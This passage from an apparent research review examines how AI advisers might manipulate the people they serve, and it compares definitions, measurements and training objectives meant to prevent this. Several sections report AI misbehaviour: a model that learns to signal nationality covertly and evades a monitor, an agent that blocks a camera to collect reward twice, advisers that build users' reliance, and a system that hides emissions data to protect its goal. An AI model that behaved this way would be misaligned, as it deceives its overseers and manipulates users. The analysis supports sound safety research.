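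Like the incentive test, the benefit condition doesn't separate manipulating from informing. That distinction therefore depends on the other conditions, which still have their old problems. Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition covers images of the dangers of smoking, and perhaps some harmless entertainment, such as a joke that depends on a moment's false belief. As safety researchers, they would rather know about such behaviour even when it helps people. The definition can also be too narrow. They list compliments and praise first among possible manipulative tactics, yet open flattery clearly meets none of the three conditions unless "bypassed" covers any non-rational influence.

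*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes four axes along which definitions of manipulation can vary (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) but doesn't settle on one definition. Incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, and imitation is a realistic way for a system to manipulate without an incentive to do so. For example, a language model that learns to predict internet text can pick up manipulative phrasing from novels, although its objective doesn't reward it for changing a reader's mind.

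Requiring intent doesn't fill the gap. The paper counts a system as intending a behaviour if one can understand the system as planning around the behaviour's effect on some objective. One proposal it discusses, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, is roughly that an agent intends an action if it performed the action, had an alternative, and expected no alternative to be better. This causal definition helps with accidents. A system trying out random actions during training may happen to send a covert, harmful message, and calling that manipulation seems too harsh, even if the message raises the system's reward. But the definition doesn't separate the lab report from the frightening story, because in each case the adviser sends the message it expects to work best.

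Philosophers also disagree about whether a system without human-like intentions can manipulate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests variations of a website and keeps the ones that sell the most. One could say that the algorithm manipulates only in a loose sense, or that manipulation doesn't require intent. One could also blame the designers for not taking enough care over how the algorithm would influence people.

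*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* treats covertness as a likely prerequisite for manipulation. It calls an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't agree. On this view, a teenager who openly nags a reluctant parent is using coercion, which seems too strong a word. Covertness is also hard to measure, because people may misunderstand how a system works, and asking them whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

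Harm is the most openly normative axis, because someone has to decide which changes are bad for a person. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* keeps that decision separate by describing modes of influence in non-moralised terms, so that calling something manipulation doesn't imply that it is wrong. The philosopher Allen Wood recommends the same approach, because he thinks people should identify the facts that give them reason to condemn an act rather than build the condemnation into the word. People can then say that an interrogator manipulated a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is and still call the act justified, as many would.

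However, a non-moralised definition can still depend on other kinds of norms. Someone who calls a patient's fear excessive needs a view about how much fear would be reasonable, even if they don't say that the adviser did anything wrong. Taking the moral judgment out of the definition therefore doesn't reduce it to causes and incentives.

### Measuring manipulation in conversations

Akbulut and colleagues had to measure ideas like these in their nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro. They borrow Noggle's term "faulty mental state" for what manipulation induces in a person, and combine it with the idea that manipulation circumvents reason. They distinguish two kinds of harm. They argue that the process of manipulation is harmful in itself because it doesn't respect the person's deliberation. The outcome is also harmful if the manipulation changes her beliefs or behaviour in a way that is against her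 interests.

They measured the process by counting manipulative cues. To measure the outcome, they asked participants for their position on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after at least five rounds of conversation. Participants counted as having reversed their belief if they started on the opposite side of the midpoint from the model's goal and finished on the same side as the goal. When the model had only a hidden goal, its instructions also forbade deception and invented misinformation.

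The table compares the odds of a reversal among people who talked to the model with the odds among people who read one-sided cards instead. A value of 1 would mean no difference.

| Topic | Model told to use manipulative cues | Model given only a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Finance | 3.44 | 3.05 |
| Health | 1.42 | 0.79 |

In the health studies, 55% of the participants who could reverse their preference did so after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, compared with 46% after reading the cards and 41% after talking to the model with only a hidden goal. The difference between 46% and 41% could be due to chance. The instruction to manipulate made a statistically significant difference to reversals only in the health studies.

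Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only for conversations about public policy. In those conversations, instructing the model to manipulate more than tripled the share of responses with a cue but had no significant effect on how many people reversed their beliefs. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position if their conversation included appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to if the model maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting.

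The outcome measure counts any change of mind, so it can't detect a faulty mental state. Akbulut and colleagues couldn't easily have checked whether participants chose the wrong supplement either, because neither invented product was clearly better. Causing participants real harm would also have been unethical, so they used any change of mind as a proxy for a harmful one.

That leaves the process measure to distinguish manipulation from other persuasion, which it does through its definitions of the cues. A response appeals to fear if it provokes "excessive" negative emotion by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones. Scapegoating means blaming someone "unfairly", without sufficient justification. A false promise offers a reward that is "highly unlikely" to arrive. Anyone applying these definitions has to judge what is excessive, fair or likely. Akbulut and colleagues' main definition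 of manipulation also includes the word "deliberately". But the language model that did most of the rating was given only the conversation, so it could at best infer why the tested model had used a cue.

The rating model agreed with outside experts on about 95% of clear examples. Akbulut and colleagues then collected harder cases from responses that an earlier version of the model had flagged. The rating model agreed with ordinary human raters on only 57% of these. Experts also rated a small sample of the hard cases. Their agreement was 0.15 with the rating model and −0.05 with the ordinary raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the rating model is closer to the experts than ordinary people are, but 0.15 is very weak agreement.

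A rater classifying the frightening story would need to know how rare the complication is and how much fear it warrants. The photograph of the smoker's lungs would probably pass, because nothing in it is exaggerated. Open flattery isn't one of the eight cues, so an adviser could use it in every response without raising its score.

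## Removing the incentive to influence the principal

Most definitions of manipulation require someone to judge how much fear is excessive, or when a message gives a person a reason. A developer might avoid those judgments by ensuring that an adviser gains nothing from changing the person it advises. Farquhar and colleagues do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* by training a system as if its actions had no effect on people's preferences, so it has no incentive to influence them, for better or worse. But an adviser trained this way may also have no incentive to inform anyone.

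### Cutting the paths to delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political views are an example. Designers may think it wrong to rank such views, or may not trust themselves to do it well, and a system that set out to change people's views could do harm. The code that computes a system's own reward can also be delicate, because a system that altered the code could remove the penalty for altering it.

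Leaving delicate state out of the reward doesn't protect that state. A recommender system rewarded only for clicks can still get more of them by making its users' tastes more predictable.

Farquhar and colleagues instead change which effects of an action count towards the reward. They divide the world at each moment into a delicate part, Z, and everything else, S. Ordinary training credits an action with all the reward that follows from it, while a path-specific objective counts only the effects that travel along chosen causal paths. Here the designers cut every arrow to later values of Z from the system's actions and from S. They include the arrows from S because an action could otherwise affect Z through S.

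With those arrows gone, Z has to get its value from somewhere else. The designers fill in the value it would have had if the system had taken some default action a₀, which Farquhar and colleagues call its "natural" distribution. Write U(a, z) for the total reward when the system takes action a and the delicate state follows the course z. Ordinary training looks for the action that maximises

E[U(a, Z(a))],

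while the path-specific objective looks for the action that maximises

E[U(a, Z(a₀))].

The term Z(a₀) is the same for every action, so no action can score better than another through its effect on Z. In the cut graph, no directed path runs from the action to Z, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on Z. But the designers have cut the arrows only in the reward calculation. The system's actions still affect people, and it can still observe their preferences and respond to them.

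Z(a₀) is a counterfactual, so designers have to estimate it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

- A policy baseline simulates how Z would have developed if a trusted policy had been choosing the actions.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how Z usually changes, without simulating any policy.
- A fixed state keeps Z at a recorded value, such as the one it had at the start.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. A fixed state requires only a record, and works if Z would have changed little anyway. Whichever they use, the estimate must not depend on the action they are evaluating, or the incentive will return.

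### Two experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method in a small grid world, where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is slow and earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, and its objective fixes that position at "on the path". Because the objective counts the short way as blocked even after a push, the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way for a reward of 1.

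The designers also kept a hidden score that subtracts 11 for pushing someone into the river, and neither agent trained on it. The standard agent gets −1 on this score and the path-specific agent gets 1. The hidden score represents harms that designers care about but can't write down, although in a world this simple they could have just penalised pushing.

The path-specific agent takes the short way if the person has fallen into the river for some other reason. In another version, the agent acts at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes pushes the person by accident and then uses the clear path. It averages 1.43 on the ordinary reward and 0.9 on the hidden score. An adviser trained like this could frighten a patient by accident and then exploit her fear.

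The second experiment used a simulated recommender system built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. A population of recommenders picks articles for ten types of user. Users who click on an article visit more often, and all users grow more interested in the topics they see. Periodically, copies of the best-scoring recommenders replace the worst, which favours recommenders that attract predictable users and make them even more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

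Over 100 runs, all three estimates slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. The recommendations stayed about as accurate, and loyalty changed as much as before. Preferences still drifted, even when a program picked the articles at random, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. Accurate recommendations speed up the drift whether or not the recommender gains from it, because they repeatedly show users the same topics.

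### Harm without an incentive

Removing the incentive to change someone's preferences is enough only if those preferences are stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. This is a hypothesis, and stability is much harder to prove than instability, which a single example can show. They also describe a user who happens to be most interested in content that would radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to change that user's views would still recommend the content because it is interesting.

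Stability is an even stronger assumption for an adviser. The patient relies on the adviser for facts about her body, so a careless message could change her belief as easily as a calculated one.

Path-specific effects are also hard to measure. Suppose a user's visit today affects their later clicks both by making them more loyal and by changing their tastes, and the objective counts only the effect through loyalty. To measure that effect, an experimenter would have to observe someone whose loyalty had responded to the visit but whose tastes were as if they had stayed away, which no experiment can arrange. For effects over more than one time step, designers need further assumptions or a simulation whose functions they know. Building a realistic simulation of how people respond to manipulative messages might require sending such messages to real people.

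A poor estimate still removes the incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on the system's action. But the system may make worse decisions, because it is planning around preferences that people don't actually have.

### An adviser with nothing to gain

Suppose the designers of the treatment adviser classify the patient's belief about which treatment is better as delicate. The path-specific objective then scores each policy as if she still believed medication was better, as she does when she receives no message.

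| Adviser's policy | Actual expected utility | Score with belief held at its no-message value |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay silent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Show the lab report when surgery is better | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Tell the frightening story when surgery is better | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Tell the frightening story to every patient | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The adviser has no reason to tell the story, but it also has no reason to show the report or to avoid the last policy, which sends every patient to surgery when only a fifth of them need it. Any small additional reward would determine what it does. If sending messages carried a penalty, the adviser would stay silent, and if the company rewarded long conversations, it might tell the story.

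A different baseline wouldn't help. Suppose the designers filled in the belief the patient would have had if a trusted adviser always showed her the report when surgery is better. Every policy in the table would then score 1.0, because the objective would credit the adviser for the report whether or not it sent it. The recommender avoided this problem because it could still earn clicks by matching articles to people's existing tastes, whereas the treatment adviser can help the patient only by changing her belief.

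Steven Byrnes (2026) raises a more general objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He likes the idea of an AI system that supplies relevant information without aiming at what people end up wanting. But he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover and explain important truths, and he doubts that anyone can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it. A good teacher who notices that a student is confused and tries another explanation is deliberately trying to change what the student believes. The treatment example supports his objection. Rewriting the hard-to-follow report so that it convinces 99 patients in 100, instead of 90, would raise its value from 0.98 to 0.998, but the path-specific objective scores both versions at 0.8, so training would never favour the clearer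 one.

One possible reply is that a system can be informative without gaining anything from being believed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Training rewards it for fitting a fixed set of data, never for what happens after someone hears its answer. The proposal also bars developers from choosing between versions of the system based on how they performed after release. Asked whether surgery is better for this patient, the predictor would give a high probability if her test results supported it, whether or not anyone acted on the answer.

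Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data about equally well, before training favours any of them. The second is the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small, but they haven't trained the proposed system and measured either one.

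Even if the proposal works, it answers only part of Byrnes's objection. The predictor can give the patient an accurate probability, but it has no incentive to detect that she has misunderstood it. Someone still has to decide which questions to ask it and how to present the answers, and Bengio and colleagues leave those decisions to separate software that people can inspect. If that software chooses its wording so that patients will understand, it has an incentive to influence their beliefs. The frightening story is ruled out here because the predictor can only output probabilities and its training rewards accurate ones. In the table, the missing incentive alone didn't rule it out.

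Designers could also leave the incentive in place and reward accuracy directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a person who observes an AI system's actions and can veto them. A system that aims at people's welfare keeps its incentive to control what this person observes, unless its goal also includes the accuracy of the observation, or the person's informed decision, as an end in itself. Rewarding an accurate belief about which treatment is better wouldn't separate the two treatment advisers, because the report and the story both leave the patient with the right answer. Rewarding an informed decision might separate them, but the designers would first have to define "informed".

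### Protecting values but not factual beliefs

Perhaps the mistake was to treat all of the patient's beliefs as delicate. Suppose the designers replace B with two variables. F is what she believes about her body and the treatments, and V is what she cares about, such as how much she minds an operation. The message can reach her choice along two paths:

M → F → C and M → V → C.

If the designers cut only the arrow from M to V, the adviser can still gain by showing her the report, but not by directly making her care less about having an operation.

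Facts also change what people want, so the diagram needs an arrow from F to V. A patient who learns how long people take to recover from surgery may start to care much more about avoiding it. Byrnes raised this point against a proposal by Max Harms, another researcher, to penalise an AI for changing people's values. Harms replied that by values he meant what people want for its own sake, not their plans for getting it. An AI could tell him that a shop was shut, even though that would change his plan to go there. But it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his criticism, but said he had no good idea how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he works on.

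Harms's distinction makes sense for the shop, but the stories about pigs could all be true. Harms also worries about an AI that changes his values by telling him a series of facts. If the designers keep the arrow from F to V, the adviser can gain by choosing facts for their effect on the patient's values. If they cut it, as Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrows from S to Z, the adviser has no reason to seek that effect, but no reason to avoid it. The patient is then safe only if her values are stable when she learns new facts. The adviser would also plan as if her values will never change, even when it could predict that they will.

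It may not be possible to split a person's beliefs this neatly. The recommender simulation had separate variables for tastes and loyalty by design. A patient's trust in surgeons, her estimate of the risks and her dread of the operation all affect one another, so a message about one is likely to change the others.

The problem is worse for systems that learn their goals from people's feedback, because that feedback depends on all of a person's beliefs at once. To protect only the delicate beliefs, designers would need to know what feedback the person would have given if those beliefs had stayed the same and the rest had changed.

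Freezing the system's goals between updates can create a new incentive to influence people. For example, an AI system might run a company for profit because the shareholders currently want that. If it plans for the next update, it can protect this goal by hiding data about the company's emissions, so that the shareholders never ask it to reduce them. A system that ignores future updates has no such incentive, but its plans may fail because its goal will change later. Developers could instead use each round of feedback only to train a new system. The old system would then gain nothing by changing people's minds, but its messages might still change them, and the new system would be trained on their changed feedback.

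### Permitting some influence

A less drastic approach is to let a system try to influence people's beliefs only for certain purposes. In the discussion of Byrnes's post, one reader suggested permitting specific kinds of influence that mostly don't aim at anything beyond the question at hand. For example, an AI system could help a company's staff understand the issues when they write rules for the company's models, without planning for which rules they will choose. If it expected a rule to work badly, it could explain why in a note, but it shouldn't frame the discussion to get a different rule. Another reader suggested that a system should try to help people fully understand the arguments, but not try to affect their conclusions.

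That second suggestion works fairly well in the patient's case. The designers could reward the adviser if the patient can explain what her test results mean, and ignore which treatment she picks. The lab report would then score better than the story, and a clear report would score better than an obscure one, which largely answers Byrnes. But someone has to decide what the test of understanding covers. If it asked only about the dangers of medication, an adviser could get full marks for a very one-sided explanation. A third reader pointed out that conspiracy theorists also want people to understand their arguments.

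Limiting how far ahead a system plans is easier to put into practice, and researchers have trained systems this way. Farquhar and colleagues compared *MONA*, which replaces future rewards with an overseer's forecast, with ordinary reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a language model summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then approved or rejected each loan using only its summary. The data rewarded decisions based on nationality. With ordinary training, but not with *MONA*, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor failed to notice. In a grid world, an agent with ordinary training learned to block a camera so it could collect a reward twice, while the *MONA* agent did the task as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced that difference.

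The result depends on what the overseer's approval is based on. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a frozen model did with the summaries, the trained model went back to signalling nationality. An overseer of the treatment adviser would therefore have to judge each message by whether it looks helpful in advance, not by how the patient fares afterwards. The method also can't prevent manipulation that takes only one step, such as Farquhar and colleagues' example of a chatbot that picks replies to match the user's beliefs instead of the truth. The frightening story needs only one message too, so an overseer would still have to recognise what is wrong with it.

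Short horizons are more useful against influence that builds up over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an adviser that receives approval in each round of a conversation. The adviser can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that increases the person's reliance, which is the share of the time that they simply do what it recommends. People who rely on the adviser more also rate it more highly. In Oberman's example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round. Starting from no reliance, it raises approval by 0.01 in every later round, and each round counts for 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the 14 later rounds add about 0.097 in total, which is less than the approval lost, so the adviser does better by not building reliance. With a sixteenth round, the total gain rises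 to about 0.102, and the adviser's best policy is to build reliance.

Wiping the adviser's influence after every 15 rounds would therefore remove this incentive, but it would also remove beneficial continuity. It wouldn't limit how much the adviser could influence someone within a session, especially someone who trusted it from the start, and it wouldn't undo the effects of earlier advice. Oberman also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks another route. A patient who works out what her lab report implies is doing much the same thing, so the model doesn't cover the kind of influence a good adviser is supposed to have.

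## Comparing the principal with how they would have been without the influence

An adviser may change people without gaining anything from it, or gain a great deal while doing them good. Another family of tests is therefore based on what happens to the principal, not on what the adviser gains. These tests compare the principal's beliefs or values with a baseline, the beliefs or values they would have had in some other specified case, and count movement away from it as bad. Somebody has to choose that case, and candidates include what the principal would be like if the adviser had done nothing, how they would have developed anyway, and what they would conclude after ideal reflection.

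### If the adviser had done nothing

Max Harms's 2024 proposal to penalise an AI for changing people's values uses inaction as the baseline. It was part of an attempt to define corrigibility, roughly an AI system's readiness to let people correct it. Write V for what the principal values, π for the AI's policy and π₀ for the policy of doing nothing. Harms scores a policy by

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

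Empowerment is how much the policy increases the principal's power compared with doing nothing, where someone has power to the extent that their values shape the world through their actions. The function "sim" measures how similar two probability distributions are, from 1 if they are identical down to 0 if they don't overlap. Harms measures manipulation with the same ingredients:

manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1.

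A policy scores zero if it doesn't reduce the principal's power and leaves their values as they would have been.

Suppose that, without advice, there is an 80% chance that a patient will care more about avoiding an operation than about recovering quickly. After a frank conversation about living with her illness, the chance is 50%. Harms suggests sim = exp(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here

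D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22,

so the similarity is 0.8. If the conversation doesn't reduce her power, its manipulation score is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. A frightening story that moved her values by the same amount, and also left her power intact, would score 0.25 too.

Harms acknowledges that the measure discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would welcome on reflection, even by discussing the history of philosophy. He adopted it only because it works in toy problems. Byrnes criticised the same measure, arguing that plain facts change what people want. Harms replied by limiting V to what people want for its own sake. This answers the objection for facts that change only someone's plans, because the similarity then stays at 1.

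The same reply works for the lab report, which changes only which treatment the patient thinks is better. But the frightening story may also change only that. If so, its similarity is also 1, and only the empowerment term can count against it. That term might do so if a frightened patient would choose surgery whatever she valued. But it would then be measuring how her choice depends on her values, and comparing her values with the baseline would have contributed nothing.

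Inaction is also a poor baseline when other people are trying to manipulate the principal. If a propagandist would have manipulated her had the AI done nothing, protecting her moves her values away from the baseline. Harms acknowledges that the AI might even manipulate her on the propagandist's behalf. The comparison becomes stranger over long periods, because if the AI did nothing, its owners would probably switch it off and build another one. If that second AI would be expected to change their values, the first would score better by making the same change.

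Harms therefore suggested comparing the principal's values over a very short time, for instance with what they would be if the AI froze for one minute. An AI could then help her build defences against propaganda when she asked. But a short comparison is bad at detecting gradual change, because the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the shift. Suppose the AI moves the patient from 80% to 50% in thirty steps of one percentage point, each with its own baseline. Every step gets a similarity above 0.999, and the product of all thirty is about 0.993, compared with 0.8 for the same change made at once.

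One reader of Harms's proposal suggested a more permissive baseline, the amount of influence the AI would have if it carried out the request in an ordinary way. Someone who asks an AI to teach them philosophy presumably expects to change their mind about something. Harms liked the idea but worried that an AI might use the permitted amount of influence for something else, such as letting a propagandist influence the student in return for resources. The reader agreed that the kind of influence would have to be ordinary too, which requires a view about which kinds of influence suit a philosophy lesson.

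Harms has since withdrawn the whole formula, for a reason unrelated to the baseline. His measure of power subtracts how good the result of the principal's choice is when judged by other, randomly chosen values. An AI could therefore raise its score by making that result terrible by almost anyone's standards.

### How the principal would have developed anyway

People's values change without advisers too, so perhaps the baseline should be how the person's values would have developed without the influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget this and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might have soothed her worries about health because this would make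 her easier to satisfy. She would end up content with the change, although the prospect might have horrified her at the start.

They represent such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores every step. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same person can score the same step differently under a different θ. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

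The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the whole sequence of cognitive states if the AI does nothing at every step. A policy π influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π₀),

where H is the number of steps. An objective creates an incentive for reward influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person in this sense.

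This kind of incentive is broader than an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects, such as a lasting fear of doctors that doesn't benefit the adviser. But the definition doesn't distinguish the story from the lab report. A patient who receives no message never believes that surgery is better, but with either adviser she believes it 20% of the time. If θ also includes her fear, the two advisers affect θ differently, but both change it from the baseline, and the definition doesn't rank the changes.

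It can also be unclear what doing nothing would mean. A recommender system, for example, has to show its users something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as the inactive choice, because a site that ranked articles by votes would probably show it. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows.

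| Who is scoring | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Each version applies its scores to every step, including steps at which Bob has the other views. The original Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them.

Suppose the system adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time, much as a recommender adds up clicks. Over H steps, doing nothing totals 10H. Showing conspiracy theories every time totals −100 + 100(H − 1), because the original Bob gives −100 at the first step and the changed Bob gives 100 at each later one. Doing nothing has the higher total over two steps (20 against 0), but influence has the higher total over three (100 against 30), and its lead grows by 90 with every further step. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that,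 with two cognitive states and a permanent change, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive for influence if the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any the system could get without it.

A score of −100 may be too mild if Bob really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist. With three steps, a first score below −170 would remove the incentive, but with ten steps it would have to be below −800. The original Bob could exaggerate his dislike to protect himself, but then the other Bob could exaggerate in reply, and nothing would stop them from continuing. Adding their scores also assumes that both versions use the same scale.

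Treating Bob's views as part of the state of the world and writing a single reward function for everything doesn't help either. The designers would still have to decide which version of Bob provides the evaluation that the function records at each step.

### Eight objectives for a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for making that decision on several small examples, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In that example, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He won't become one unless his AI assistant encourages him, and if he does, he will dislike the life. The table shows what each objective recommends for Derek and for Bob, who starts with his original views and has at least three steps left.

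| Objective | Who scores each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Show conspiracy theories | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Show conspiracy theories | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at that step if the AI had done nothing | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
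| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the AI must not alter their natural development | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with the AI ignoring all later steps | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

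Scoring a system by the person's initial views means it can't change the scoring by changing those views, but it can also reward the system for preventing change. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, this objective rewards the system for keeping him one, even if he later has doubts. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a cooking game in which players come to enjoy whatever job they do. A robot that serves a player's initial taste for carrying plates has a reason to stop that player from ever handling an onion, in case they learn to like it.

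Under the natural shifts objective, the scoring changes as the person would have changed without the system's influence. This is close to the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues, which fill in delicate state from a "natural" distribution. Derek's case shows that using the baseline to score outcomes doesn't keep the person near the baseline. Left alone, he would go on wanting to be a poet and would give a poet's life a high score. The system therefore encourages him, and he ends up as someone who gives that life a score of −10 at every step. The baseline can also be bad, because a person's natural development may include mistakes that an adviser could have helped them avoid.

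Requiring the AI to leave the natural development unchanged prevents this, but it also rules out teaching, therapy and most advice. In most of the examples, the only policy left is inaction.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, tries to leave room for good influence. Write EU_θ(π) for the total score that version θ expects from policy π. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ that the person could reach.

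Among such policies, ParetoUD selects one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. The original Bob gives three steps of inaction a total of 30, the highest total he can give, so he vetoes every policy that would show him conspiracy theories. No version of the person ends up worse off by their own scoring than if the system hadn't existed, but a single version can block a change that all the others want.

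ParetoUD requires unanimity, but it can still approve a message that works by frightening someone. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy because Charlie's initial self scores it well for getting him to drink the right amount, and his anxious selves also prefer two units to one. Yet he ends up scoring his own situation at −5, down from −1 before the AI influenced him.

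The initial Charlie doesn't count the anxiety against the policy because his reward function covers only water, as valued by a man who isn't anxious. The model gives him no direct way to object to becoming anxious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one cognitive state to another. Charlie could then object to how the AI changed him, but the test would rely more on his objection than on the comparison with inaction.

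### One structure, two stories

Carroll and colleagues argue that no general rule can get all such cases right if it relies only on the structure of the decision process. They keep the numbers from Bob's case and change the story. Diana is tired and on the couch, scrolling on her phone. At each step, her AI personal trainer can either do nothing or nudge her to work out. A nudge makes her energetic, and doing nothing leaves her tired or lets her become tired again. When she is tired, she rates inaction 10 and a nudge −100. When she is energetic, she rates inaction −100 and a nudge 100. While energetic, she also wants the nudges for times when she will be tired and won't want them.

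Bob's and Diana's decision processes have the same states, actions, transitions and scores, with different labels. "Original" in Bob's corresponds to "tired" in Diana's, "conspiracy theorist" to "energetic", and "show conspiracy theories" to "nudge". Yet many people would side with the original Bob over the conspiracy theorist, and with the energetic Diana over the tired one. If they are right, the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.

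Any rule that uses only the causal structure, and ignores what the parts are called, must give the same answer for Bob and Diana because their cases have the same structure. It recommends influence in both cases or in neither, so it is wrong about one of them. This includes rules that compare influence with inaction, because Bob and Diana depart from their natural development in exactly the same way. Each of the eight objectives gives the same answer for both cases. For example, real-time reward recommends showing Bob the conspiracy theories and nudging Diana, while ParetoUD recommends influencing neither.

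The argument depends on the two verdicts being opposite, and a reader could reject that. Nudging Diana, who is tired and has asked for peace, may be paternalistic, as Carroll and colleagues recognise. They call leaving her alone roughly acceptable and are unsure about nudging her. A reader who thinks the AI should leave both people alone has no counterexample yet, though it would probably be easy to find a story with the same numbers in which the influence is more clearly good.

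Even if the two cases get opposite verdicts, the result covers only this model and others with the same variables, so a different causal model might still separate them. Conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, but a workout needn't give Diana any. A model with a variable for whether their beliefs are true would differ between the two cases, and a rule could use that difference. The same is true of a model that includes how each message works or whether Diana could ignore the nudge.

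Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description. They reply that designers can't expect to include everything that matters, or to get it all from people's feedback, so in practice systems will face cases that they can't tell apart but that deserve different treatment. This is plausible, but weaker than an impossibility proof. It also leaves the designer of a richer model to choose the extra variables. Nothing in the transitions or the scores explains why truth matters to the verdict on Bob and the colour of his phone doesn't.

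For two known cases, a designer could write an objective that treats Bob and Diana differently. But a social media system influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once, and nobody can write a separate objective for every case in advance.

### Learning what someone values without steering the answer

Some designs avoid choosing between versions of a person by having the AI learn what to aim for. But a system that learns its goal from a person's answers can gain by influencing those answers. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have. The process is unriggable if the reward function the system can expect to learn is the same whatever policy the system follows. It is uninfluenceable if the system learns only by finding out facts about the environment, and those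 facts determine how likely each reward function is.

Suppose an adviser thinks a patient is equally likely to care more about recovering quickly or about avoiding an operation. A plan that matches her goal is worth 10 if the goal is quick recovery and 4 if it is avoiding the operation, and a plan that doesn't match is worth nothing. A neutral question gets a truthful answer. With a leading question, everyone who wants a quick recovery says so, but so do 80% of the people who would rather avoid the operation, so 90% of patients say they want a quick recovery.

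If the adviser adopts whatever goal the patient states, a neutral question is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. A leading question is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so the adviser does better by asking it. This process is riggable because the leading wording raises the chance of learning the easier goal from 50% to 90%.

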